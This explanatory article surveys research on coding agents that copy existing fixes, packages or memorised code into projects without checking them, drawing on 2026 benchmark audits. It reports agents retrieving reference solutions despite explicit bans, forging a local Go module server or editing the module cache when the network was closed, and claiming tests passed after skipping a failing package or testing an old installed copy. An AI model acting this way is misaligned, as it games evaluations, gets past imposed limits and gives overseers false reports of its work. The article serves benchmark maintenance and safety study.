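# Coding agents that apply retrieved code without verifying it

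## What does it mean for an agent to apply retrieved code without verification?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop to read files, run commands, search and edit. Many coding agents can reach the web, public code repositories and the servers that distribute software packages, so they often find a finished solution to the problem they are working on. Retrieved code is code that an agent obtained from outside its task and did not write. An agent applies such code without verification when it puts the code into a project without first making any check that could have led it to reject the code.

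*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a typical run from an audit of how models behave on benchmarks. Jain, who did the audit, works at Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had to fix a bug in Apache Druid, an open-source database. Druid's developers had already fixed the bug and merged the fix into their public GitHub repository. The agent queried GitHub, found which files the merged change touched, and reproduced the change in its own copy of the project. Jain does not say whether it ran any tests before submitting. The copying did no harm, and on a benchmark it hardly could, because the benchmark's builders treat the developers' fix as the right answer.

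A run of this kind ends when the agent declares the task complete, but that declaration is weak evidence that the task is done. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a set of 1,750 trajectories, each a full record of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt at a task. One model in the set submitted work in all of its trials, but an external check found the task resolved in only 44% of them. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, also documents agents misreporting their own work.

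### How outside code enters an agent's work

A simple program runs the model in a loop. Before each step, it sends the model a context containing standing instructions (the system prompt), the task and the record of what has happened so far. The model responds with a request for one tool. The program executes the request, adds the output to the record and sends everything back, until the model asks to finish. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) implements this loop in 18 lines of Python in Ark, a small agent for teaching and research. Ark's model can choose among five actions, including running the project's tests. The system prompt recommends running them when the task is a fix, but the loop doesn't require a passing test run before finishing, so the model decides whether to test.

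Ark's tools cannot reach the network, but many agents in daily use have a shell. With it they can run any command the machine allows and bring in outside code in several ways.

An agent can retrieve code from upstream, the original project that a copy of the code or a dependency comes from. Projects usually keep their history in git, a version-control system that stores each change as a commit. Git can print a commit as a patch, a set of line changes that a program can apply to source files. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research institute Center for AI Safety (CAIS), notes that an agent with an unrestricted shell can search for the patched code over the network or find the fix in the git history already on its disk, since a careless copy of a repository may include commits later than the one the agent is working on. Applying the fix then takes little work. Rajendhran's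 *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* reports an agent that searched the project's pull requests (proposed changes, with their discussion), fetched the main branch, found the exact commit and cherry-picked it, which means that git replayed the commit onto the agent's copy without the agent needing to edit any code.

Forums and documentation supply shorter snippets, which usually come with no version number, tests or record of who checked them. The agent has to fit each snippet into the surrounding code.

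Packages bring in far more code at once. A project's dependencies are packages of other people's code that it needs in order to run. A package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, stores packages by name and version number, and a package manager downloads them along with their own dependencies. Almost anyone can publish on the large registries, and attackers can register names that language models tend to invent. Some package formats also allow an install script, which lets the publisher run any program on the user's machine during installation. An agent should check such a package before installing it, because any later test runs on a machine that has already executed the publisher's code. Agents also use registries to look up source code. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) shows an agent trying to download a release of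 the astronomy library astropy just to read one of its files.

A plugin or skill is a bundle of instructions, often with scripts, that extends the agent itself. The agent loads it when a task seems to need it. The instructions enter the context and the scripts run with the agent's permissions, so a bad plugin or skill can affect every task that follows.

An agent without network access may still find existing code to copy on the local machine. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) tested agents for the security company Endor Labs and told them not to recover existing fixes. During a task on Mako, a Python template library, Anthropic's agent Claude Code found an installed copy of Mako with the working code in a directory left behind by a testing tool. The agent printed the relevant function, said that it confirmed an implementation the agent had already reasoned out, and copied the function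 character for character, including an internal comment. Compagna found no sign of that earlier reasoning in the trajectory.

Code that a model recalls from its training data is a borderline case. Compagna found models reproducing upstream fixes down to long comments and vulnerability identifiers that appeared nowhere in the task. No tool call fetches such code, so the trajectory contains no address or version for a reviewer to look up. Compagna also remarks that human developers rely on things they have seen before, and that this is not necessarily wrong outside a benchmark. But a remembered fix is as untested as a downloaded one, because someone wrote it for some state of the project and nobody has yet tried it on the current one.

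### Reuse and verification

Reusing an upstream fix is ordinary good engineering. A project's maintainers usually know its code better than the people who download it. A fix they have merged has often passed their review and tests, and adopting it makes a local copy easier to keep in step with later releases than a private fix would. A developer who wrote a new fix when a good one was already published would need to justify it. Jain, who criticises inflated benchmark scores, says that the goal "is not to ban normal tool use", and Adams and colleagues call mapping a problem onto similar, solved ones a key software engineering capability. Benchmark designers penalise lookup because they want to measure whether a model can derive a fix. A maintainer who just wants the bug fixed doesn't need to measure that, but does need some reason to think the code is right for this project, and an agent is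 at fault when it skips the check that would provide one.

Verification is any check, made before acceptance, that could have led to a rejection. Rereading a patch to summarise it is therefore not verification, and neither is running a test suite that never executes the changed lines. A check can also be run on the wrong code. In another of Jain's cases, an agent tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a command-line tool for handling data, but used the copy of jq installed on the system, which dated from after the fix. The bug did not appear, but this gave the agent no information about the source code it was supposed to repair. The agent correctly inferred that somebody had solved the problem, and this pushed it towards searching for the solution.

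### Four questions about a retrieved fix

Checks differ in what they can find out, and for a retrieved fix it helps to keep four questions apart:

1. Did the code come from its stated source?
2. Is it the version that somebody reviewed?
3. Does it repair this code?
4. Does it do anything else?

A fix can pass one of these and fail another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a widely used coding benchmark, describes a case of false origin. With the network closed, some agents that could not fetch a fix set up a local stand-in for the server that supplies modules, as packages are called in the programming language Go, and served themselves a fabricated version of a module. A project might well build and pass its tests in the agent's sandbox with the forged module, even though the module did not come from the publisher it named. Establishing who published it requires provenance, the record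 of where code came from, who published it and how it was built.

Other agents on the same benchmark edited the store of downloaded modules on the machine. The module came from a genuine source and could keep its name and version number, but its contents no longer matched the reviewed release. The edit does not appear in the diff, the list of changed lines that a reviewer reads. The benchmark's maintainers now apply only the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the environment and grade it there. A copy can also differ from the current version without any tampering. In a dissertation on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, Jallow points out that the community keeps revising snippets after posting them, sometimes to remove vulnerabilities. A developer may therefore have an authentic copy of code that the community has since corrected.

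Tests check whether a fix repairs this code. A test suite is a set of small programs that run parts of a project and compare the results with the expected ones. Benchmarks in the SWE-bench family, built from bugs that real projects have fixed, use two kinds of tests, which OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix, pass-to-pass tests pass before it, and both must pass afterward. The model sees neither kind. *ChainSWE* (2026), which sets agents a series of bugs in one repository, shows how much the result depends on the starting code. In a Python library called dataclasses-jsonschema, an agent solved one bug correctly when the code already contained the proper fix for an earlier bug. When the agent had left the earlier bug unrepaired, its later patch was applied to incomplete code, and several tests that used to pass failed. The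 agent wrote this patch itself, but a genuine, carefully reviewed upstream patch depends on the surrounding code in the same way.

A fix may also resolve an error but have an unwanted effect. When an Android app opens an encrypted connection, it should check the server's certificate, a signed statement that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key, and refuse to connect if the check fails. A developer who runs into that refusal can paste in a few lines that accept any certificate. The error disappears and a test of the connection passes, but the app is no longer protected against an attacker who impersonates the server.

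### Copying before coding agents

Human developers did this on a large scale. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1.3 million free Android apps for security-related snippets that also appear on Stack Overflow. They found such code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. These figures mostly reflect the spread of a single snippet rather than general carelessness. That snippet, which disables the certificate check, appeared in 180,388 apps, more than nine-tenths of the apps with insecure snippets. Commenters on the site had attached warnings to it. Fischer and colleagues concede that their method cannot rule out that the same code reached both the site and the apps from a third source.

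An experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues gave 54 people with Android experience, most of them students, four programming tasks under time pressure and controlled which sources each could use. Participants restricted to Stack Overflow produced working code for 67% of their tasks, compared with 40% for those restricted to the official documentation. Of the working solutions, 51.4% in the Stack Overflow group were secure, compared with 85.7% in the documentation group. Each group produced 18 solutions that both worked and were secure, so the Stack Overflow group's entire lead in working code came from insecure solutions. The 2016 conference paper on the same experiment, *You Get Where You're Looking for*, reports that only 17% of the 139 discussion threads the participants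 opened contained secure snippets.

Bai, Akgul and Mazurek, in *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums*, asked developers why they use forum code without verifying it. They surveyed 133 people whose public projects appeared to reuse insecure snippets, and interviewed 15. Most seemed aware that forum code raises security concerns. Some admitted that they did not know enough to vet it, while others trusted their own skill, sometimes wrongly. Others put functionality first or thought security was someone else's job. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether more careful developers think differently.

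Coding agents can apply retrieved code faster than developers do, and the agent in Rajendhran's log went from search to applied commit without a human decision in between. The certificate snippet spread through many separate decisions by developers, whereas one model serves many projects, and any tendency it has to rely on a certain kind of source will recur in all of them. A person who types an install command has at least seen the package's name and can stop to look it up. For an agent, the install is just another tool call, and unless its operator has set it to ask permission, the publisher's script may have finished before anyone reads the record.

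Many developers use copied code without checking it, even when warned, so the chance a human has to pause first should not be overrated. An agent can run a test suite or read a long diff without getting bored, so in principle it could check retrieved code more consistently than people do. But agents' code, like people's, can still work without being secure. On Compagna's leaderboard of June 2026, which covers all agent code rather than just copied code, the combination with the best security score passed the functional tests on 84.9% of tasks and the security tests on 24.0%.

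## How often do agents fetch an existing fix and copy it?

On public benchmarks made from old bugs, several models released in 2026 fetched the existing fix in more than half of their attempts. Some of the newest models seem to do this much less often. In an audit on one company's own code, agents retrieved the finished solution in about one in seven attempts.

Researchers measure copying in two ways. One is to count the runs in which the agent found a fix and used it, usually by having a language model judge the trajectories because there are hundreds to read. The other is to repeat the tasks with the network closed and later commits removed from the git history, then compare the scores. The count measures how often agents copy, and the drop in score measures how much copying helped them. Copying can be frequent even when the drop is small, because an agent may copy a fix that it could have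 written itself.

### Rates on public benchmarks

Earlier logs contained very little copying. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a review of its own test runs on SWE-bench Verified. The agents had internet access so that they could install packages. CAISI used a search tool to check the logs and found that OpenAI's o3 had read a newer version of the code and used it to solve two of 498 tasks. It found no other model solving a task this way, but warns that it may have missed cases. Anthropic's Opus 4 opened some later commits in the git history, but never the fix for the bug it was working on.

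Jain's audit of Claude Opus 4.8, run at its highest effort setting, gave a very different result. An auditing agent read 731 trajectories from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor benchmark. It saw the task and the trajectory but not whether the attempt had passed, so the outcome could not influence its label. In 57% of the trajectories, the model found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost verbatim, and in 9% it took the fix from the git history. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. In a few runs on Jain's benchmarks, agents also obtained the hidden tests.

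Jain reports no comparison between the auditor's labels and a human reader's, so the auditor's error rate is unknown. Part of the git figure also comes from Cursor's use of old copies of the SWE-bench environments. The maintainers had already removed later commits from their own copies. The model also made more attempts to find the answer when Jain's team told it to keep working without stopping. Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a coding agent, trains its own model and prefers its own private benchmark to the public ones. But it reported a larger fall in score for its own model, Composer 2.5, than for Anthropic's.

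Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, found the same behaviour while repairing the benchmark with Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that an unnamed frontier model copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. The benchmark had 731 tasks at that stage, so the model copied on at least 48% of them.

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, which cover nine programming languages, with three runs per task. A panel of three language models checked each run for shortcuts and decided by majority vote. A shortcut meant using a solution from outside the task, whether from the web, the git history, the local disk or the model's own memory. It succeeded if the agent obtained hidden information and the information helped. Merely listing commits from outside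 the current branch counted as an attempt.

| Model | Condition | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Runs solved with a successful shortcut | All runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Network open | 60.7% | 35.7% | 80.6% |
| | Network closed | 58.7% | 15.2% | 71.2% |
| | Network open, copying forbidden | 14.2% | 2.9% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Network open | 84.7% | 63.9% | 87.7% |
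| | Network closed | 83.3% | 18.6% | 75.1% |
| | Network open, copying forbidden | 9.8% | 2.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Network open | 90.1% | 72.1% | 89.6% |
| | Network closed | 91.0% | 26.3% | 76.9% |
| | Network open, copying forbidden | 13.8% | 5.7% | 76.9% |

With the network open and no rule about outside solutions, agents got useful code most often from the upstream project, in 28% to 64% of runs depending on the model. They also searched the local git history in 18% to 34% of runs, but never successfully, because Ludwig and colleagues had removed the later commits. Closing the network hardly changed how often the agents tried.

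The same three models served as both agents and judges, so two authors checked 400 of Qwen's trajectories by hand. With the network open and the standard prompt, the human and machine labels agreed on 95% of attempts and 93% of successes, so the high rates in that condition do not seem to be an artefact of the judging.

### The newest models

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI compared successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They checked only passing attempts for what they call violations. A violation requires evidence that the agent knowingly used an illegitimate route, and that doing so either affected its grade or was meant to. One model judged each trajectory, a second challenged the verdict, and another settled any disagreement.

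The results below are for the original SWE-bench Pro. For each company, Luo and colleagues evaluate the two earlier models on the tasks that both solved, and the latest model on the tasks that all three solved.

| Model | Solved tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
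| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

The intervals are Wilson score intervals, which are still useful when a count is zero. For zero violations in n tasks, the upper end is z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 96 tasks this gives 3.85%, so the result for GPT-6 Astra is consistent with either no violations or a low rate of them.

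The main weakness of the comparison is that test conditions differed between models, and the intervals account only for chance. Luo and colleagues used the runs as they found them, without ensuring that every model had the same access to the network or to later commits. They say a change in access may have contributed to the lower rates in the latest models, and they decline to attribute the drop to better alignment. Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, while the others had one. A task was marked if any passing attempt contained a violation, so the extra attempts could have raised Opus 4.7's rate, but they cannot explain why Fable 5's was higher still.

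The human check covered only 39 trajectories, which two authors labelled as legitimate, as a violation, or as a pass that was unearned for some other reason. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. That is reassuring about clear cases, but a judge would be most likely to err on cases like the other eight, where the two disagreed.

Violations also include more than copying, such as an agent adjusting its output to match a leaked part of the answer. Still, most of the change came from copying from the git history. Across five benchmarks, Luo and colleagues attribute 33 of Fable 5's violations to the git history, compared with 7 for Fable 5.1. They attribute 84 of GPT-5.6 Sol's violations to it, compared with 1 for GPT-6 Astra.

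Another recent model, Anthropic's Opus 5, also downloaded code from the network in some runs. On the repaired tasks of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, with the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 (3.9%). Downloading the repository gives an agent access to the fix, but the count does not show how many of the 25 agents copied it. The conditions also differ from Jain's. The maintainers had removed the fixing commits from the local history and clarified many task descriptions, and Opus 5 solved 99.4% of these tasks with the network closed, so it rarely needed outside help.

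### Copying fixes that the agent could have written

When Jain's team blocked access to the web and the later history, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Before that, 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, had used a retrieved fix. If the model could not have solved any of those tasks without the fix, its score should have fallen by about 55 points.

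These figures set a lower limit on how many of the retrieved fixes the model could have done without. Tasks it had not solved by retrieval made up 45% of the benchmark. Even if the restricted model solved all of these, to reach its score it must also have solved another 28% of the benchmark, or about half of the tasks it had earlier solved by retrieval. A more natural assumption is that it again solved the tasks it had solved unaided, but none of those it had failed, which raises the share to about 74%. Both calculations assume that the audited run was the one that scored 87.1%.

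*SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives a more direct count. The unnamed model had copied the solution verbatim on 351 tasks, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) after the maintainers blocked GitHub. Some of the other 114 may have failed by chance, since agents do not solve exactly the same tasks every time. The paper cites a separate repair of the same benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Losing access to a fix should not help an agent, so those 15 probably reflect ordinary variation between runs.

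The same pattern holds for the open-weight models. Qwen solved the task using a shortcut in 72.1% of its runs, but its score fell by only 12.7 points when the network was closed. In Luo and colleagues' data, Fable 5.1 solved 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had committed a violation. GPT-6 Astra solved at least 63 of the 71 tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had committed one, with no detected violation. These comparisons between different models are weaker evidence, because they show only that some capable agent could solve the tasks without copying.

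A small fall in score doesn't show that a model rarely copies, because a model that copied only fixes it could have written itself would lose nothing. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point when Jain's team restricted access, and Jain concludes that newer models copy far more often than older ones. But Jain's detailed audit covered only Opus 4.8, so it doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 copied. Jain also found generally smaller losses in GPT models, up to GPT-5.5. These don't show that GPT models rarely copy either, and Luo and colleagues' figure for the later GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that at least one of them copied often.

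### Copying from memory and from the local disk

A model that solves a task without network access may have memorized the fix rather than worked it out. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests for this memorization before the model has seen any of the project's code. Human experts split each problem description in SWE-bench Verified into pieces, from broad to specific, and revealed them to the model one at a time. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks produced evidence of leaked knowledge, which could be as little as the name of an affected file. On more than 18%, the model reproduced parts of the actual patch or details of its tests. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of memorization, because a model can sometimes guess a file's name from a description of the bug.

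In Ludwig and colleagues' experiment, the agents relied more on memory when they could not reach the web. The share of runs with a successful shortcut from memory rose from 16% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 23% for GLM and from 21% to 34% for Qwen. These numbers are much less certain than those for web retrieval, because a download leaves a record in the trajectory but recall has to be inferred from what the model wrote. Among 100 Qwen runs with the network closed, either the human readers or the judges marked 42 as having a successful shortcut, but they agreed on only 12 of them.

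In an audit for Endor Labs, which sells security products, Compagna confirmed 182 cases of copying across the combinations of agent and model on the company's leaderboard. Of these, 137 came from the model's memory, 6 from files already in the workspace, and the remaining 39 from git history or the web. The Mako file that an agent copied character for character is one of the six. Compagna gives no overall rate. The audit identified recall from memory mainly by copied details such as comments, so it could easily have missed cases where a model remembered a short fix without them.

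### The effect of forbidding it

Ludwig and colleagues also told the agent in the prompt to write an original solution. They listed the forbidden sources, including the upstream project and the model's own memory, and warned that solutions from them would not count. With the network still open, attempts fell from 61–90% of runs to 10–14%, and the share of runs solved with a shortcut fell to 3–6%.

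The instruction's true effect was probably smaller, because the judges clearly missed cases. In the hand-checked sample, 100 of Qwen's runs had both the instruction and an open network. Human readers found successful shortcuts in 33 of them, while the judges found 10. The 33% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the sample favoured tasks on which the labels varied between conditions. The instruction also lowered scores by 7 to 13 points, close to the effect of closing the network, which is independent evidence that it worked to a considerable extent.

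Compagna's 182 cases occurred even though its prompt also forbade recovering an existing fix. Two older combinations, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and with Opus 4.6, account for 35 of the 39 cases involving git history or the web. Compagna takes this as a sign that newer models follow the ban on those sources. But an instruction cannot remove what a model has learned, and the model may not be able to distinguish a remembered fix from a new one.

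### Company code and unfinished games

The audit closest to everyday development comes from Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents and a service that builds benchmarks from a customer's code. Rajendhran examined 339 attempts to reproduce ten changes that the company had merged into its own web application. The agents received descriptions of the changes but not the solutions. In 49 attempts (14%), the agent retrieved the merged solution. It reused the solution directly in 32 of these, and in the other 17 it read and relied on the solution without directly copying it.

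Agents running xAI's Grok 4.5 retrieved the solution in 20 of 30 attempts, while all other agents did so in 29 of 309 (9%). The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which models are tested. Rajendhran then removed the later commit history, blocked GitHub and repeated the runs. Only two agents tried to fetch more history, and none of the logs contained later commits. The Grok configuration that had ranked first for quality fell to eighth, so retrieval had visibly affected the ranking in this case.

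*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to implement rules in games built with the Godot engine. Most of its 23 largest tasks come from public projects. In one of these, the benchmark's makers had emptied the functions that move a character, and the agent had to write them again. With network access, four of five combinations of model and agent software retrieved the upstream source, and Che and colleagues found direct reuse in the trajectories they inspected manually. All four combinations scored higher than they did without network access.

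These tasks were harder for the agents than those in SWE-bench Pro. With the network closed, the best of 20 combinations solved only 43% of them, so a retrieved file was more likely to supply something the agent could not have written. The comparison is rough because each task accounts for more than four percentage points, and only the prompt for the closed runs included a notice that there was no internet access.

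### From benchmarks to ordinary work

Many of the agents in these audits broke no rule they had been given. Ludwig and colleagues' standard prompt neither permitted nor forbade outside solutions, and Jain does not mention a ban. In Compagna's cases, however, the agents ignored an explicit ban.

The benchmarks also cannot show harm from copying, because the upstream fix is the accepted answer and fits the code exactly. The audits do not show how the same agent would handle a fix written for another version, or one that an attacker had altered.

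The rates also don't carry over to ordinary work. How often an agent copies a fix depends on whether one is available, whether the agent looks for it, and whether it uses what it finds. In a benchmark of old bugs, a fix always exists, and an agent with open network access can usually get it. CAISI points out that an agent repairing real-world software can't look ahead to see how someone else solved the exact problem. That is true of new bugs, but less true for teams that maintain an old release or their own modified copy of a project, because upstream may have fixed the same bug years ago.

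Ludwig and colleagues' second benchmark, DeepSWE, contains 113 tasks that its makers describe as original, so there should be fewer existing fixes to find. With the network open and the standard prompt, the three models still attempted a shortcut in 56% to 89% of runs, but succeeded in only 6% to 17%. Luo and colleagues' results also vary with the kind of task. On the four benchmarks other than SWE-bench Pro, every model's violation rate was below 13%.

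None of these audits samples the requests developers make at work. Rajendhran's is the closest because it used a company's real code, but there too each task already had a merged solution in the same repository, which is unusual for a new request. Its figure of 14% is therefore no better an estimate for working projects than Jain's 57%. The audits also focus on fixes for whole tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often agents adopt snippets or packages along the way. They count a copied fix the same way whether or not the agent tested it before submitting.

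## Do agents test what they fetch, and why do they trust it?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often coding agents test a fix after fetching it. The audits of copying don't include one, though an incident report or a system card (the safety report an AI company issues with a new model) might. Without that count, the claim that agents apply fetched fixes untested is a guess, because an agent that copies often may also test carefully. The indirect evidence is mixed, since agents write plenty of tests but often check too late or disregard the result.

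### What the audits record after retrieval

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, come closest to counting how often agents apply fetched code without testing it. They compared harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent, on SWE-bench Verified. Agents could reach the web in some early runs, so they scanned the tool calls for signs of retrieval, such as a request for a pull request's diff. Agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the upstream fix in 312 of 439 trials, and in 310 of these the agent edited a file afterward. Agents running Claude models fetched it in 4 of 445. The scan does not show whether the edits reproduced the fix or whether a test followed them.

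Among the scored DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The upstream fix passes the benchmark's tests by construction, so the higher pass rate is not evidence that the agents tested anything.

Published excerpts from single runs also don't show whether the agent tested the code it fetched. In one from Jain's audit, Cursor's model Composer 2.5 printed a commit's diff and then cherry-picked the commit. Git stops a cherry-pick when the changed lines clash with the local copy, but it doesn't run the code. Jain writes that the agent applied the patch directly, which leaves open whether it ran any tests before submitting. Luo and colleagues describe an agent running GPT-5.6 on a task from Ansible, a tool for automating system administration. The agent printed both the finished module and its test file from a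 later commit, then submitted code that matched the module almost line for line. It could have checked its code with that test file, but Luo and colleagues don't mention whether it did.

Researchers also tend to discard results that could show how an agent treats a fix it has found. Liu and Han threw out the pass rates from all their web-enabled runs. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* excluded 400 of 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to be looking for an existing upstream patch.

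### How agents test their patches

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful runs of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, 81.5% of the patches edited a test file. But the agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and few runs included a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. The order matters because a test that nobody has seen fail may pass even with the bug present.

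Agents can write tests that would reject faulty code. Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 small bugs into the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. But the study covers only patches that passed the benchmark, and it does not separate out runs in which the agent had fetched a fix.

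An agent that reads a fix before writing the test may repeat the fix's mistakes in the test. *ExecCritic* (2026), a method for training agents to write better tests, addresses this problem in agents' own patches. An agent that overlooks a condition may repair only the common case and then test only that case, so *ExecCritic* generates each test without access to the attempted repair.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports that AgentLens, a study of agents' working habits by Sahoo and colleagues, found a deficient process in 10.7% of passing trajectories. That category includes blind retries and disordered work as well as missing verification, so missing verification alone may be less common.

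### Test results that agents set aside

In one run from Luo and colleagues' appendix, an agent relied on tests of the wrong code. The agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, changed Ansible's source code and ran the tests against the changed files. A test failed, and the agent worked out that its change was the cause. The tests passed only when Python loaded an older, installed copy of Ansible without the change. The agent reasoned that "since the tests pass when using the installed ansible, we're good" and submitted its work, claiming that all tests passed. The benchmark accepted the patch. Luo and colleagues do not say that the agent had retrieved any of the patch, so the case is evidence about testing rather than copying.

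In another Opus 4.5 run, on the software project Flipt, the full test suite showed a failure in a cleanup test, and the agent acknowledged that its change was responsible. It then left out the package containing that test, ran the rest in a mode that skips slow tests, and made the same claim that the tests had passed. Luo and colleagues selected both runs as illustrations, so these examples don't show how common the behaviour is. Anthropic has released several newer models since Opus 4.5.

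In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) found related failures among 118 repair attempts by two small open-weight models. In a task on Django, a Python web framework, an agent's edit broke a function that the test runner needed to start. Neither of the two requested tests ran, yet the agent claimed to have fixed the problem. In a task on pytest, a testing tool, another agent broke the startup in a similar way but did not claim success.

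A test can also run properly and still miss the fault. In another of Gao's Django tasks, a wrapper around an output stream ignored requests to flush (send waiting text immediately). An agent made every write trigger a flush but left the explicit request broken. The patch passed because the official test writes text, requests a flush, writes again and then checks only that a flush happened at some point. The patch also made the program crash on output objects without a flush function, which the original code had handled.

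The agents in Gao's study wrote these patches themselves, but a retrieved patch could get through in the same ways, so counting every test command run after retrieval would overstate verification. It would be more useful to count only tests that executed the changed code, and to record what the agent did when one failed.

### Bug reports about code that already works

Other experiments test whether agents check before they act. For *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, FixedBench, from 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They applied the accepted fix in advance, then gave the agent the original bug report. An agent that tries to reproduce the bug should find it gone and leave the code alone. They allowed changes to tests and documentation and counted any other change as a failure.

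Gloaguen and colleagues found that the five models they tested made unneeded changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the most recent commit in the git history contained the fix. The trajectories showed that agents often did not try to reproduce the bug before patching it. Some realised that the bug was already fixed but changed the code anyway.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two models. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone. In the harder setting, they removed the git history and left the agent to install the packages it needed to run tests.

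| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Sonnet 4.6, harder setting | GPT-5.4 mini, harder setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 85.0% |

Telling the agents only to reproduce the bug made no real difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Both improved when the instruction also allowed them to leave the code alone. An instruction to run a check therefore seems to do little unless the agent treats leaving the code alone as an acceptable result.

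ETH SRI, the research group behind the benchmark, reported the same pattern in an earlier blog post on a different set of 235 tasks. GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in 24% of cases by default, in 30% when told to reproduce the bug first, and in 77% when also told it could abstain. The default rate is far below the 60.5% in the later paper, so the absolute figures depend heavily on the tasks and the prompt. In the post, Claude models and GLM-5 usually began by trying to trigger the bug, while most other models started by patching the code. On one Django task, GPT-5.4 mini ran the relevant test only after editing the code, so it could not determine from a pass whether the edit had been necessary.

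Another experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues is more directly relevant to trust in somebody else's fix. For 150 tasks, they applied an incorrect patch written by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the code still needed repair. Given only the bug report, Sonnet made no meaningful change in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini made none in 77.3%. Sonnet resolved 8.7% of these tasks, compared with 27.3% when it started from the unpatched code. GPT-5.4 mini resolved 5.3%, compared with 24.4%. When allowed to abstain, the two models left the faulty code alone more often, in 81.3% and 93.6% of cases respectively.

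A wrong patch already in place made both models much less likely to solve the task. It is less clear whether they trusted the patch or failed to see its fault. The weaker model had failed these tasks, so the remaining faults may have been hard to detect. The agents also had not chosen or fetched the patch themselves, whereas they would do both with retrieved code.

### Existing flaws as a model for new code

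Agents also repeat flaws in the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in versions of a repository that differed only in the security of existing code. They compared the share of attempts in each version that produced working code without the vulnerabilities they tested for.

In 96 backend tasks, the agent had to write a new web application in a repository that already contained finished ones. The new application did not depend on the existing ones, so the agent did not need to copy from them. When the neighbouring applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure results was 3.4 percentage points lower on average than when there were no neighbouring applications.

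The effect was much larger in 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory-safety vulnerability, where a mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory it should use, and had the agent write the missing piece. The project contained similar code elsewhere. One version of each task included the necessary safeguard in that code, such as a check on the size of an input, and the other version left it out. The share of secure results was 35.4 points lower on average when the similar code lacked the safeguard. A result counted as secure if the project built and withstood an attack on that particular flaw, which is a modest standard.

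Insecure code had little effect when its flaws were of a kind irrelevant to the task. This suggests that agents imitate specific patterns rather than become generally careless in a bad repository. Relevant insecure code also affected recent models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Sun and colleagues tested on the C and C++ tasks.

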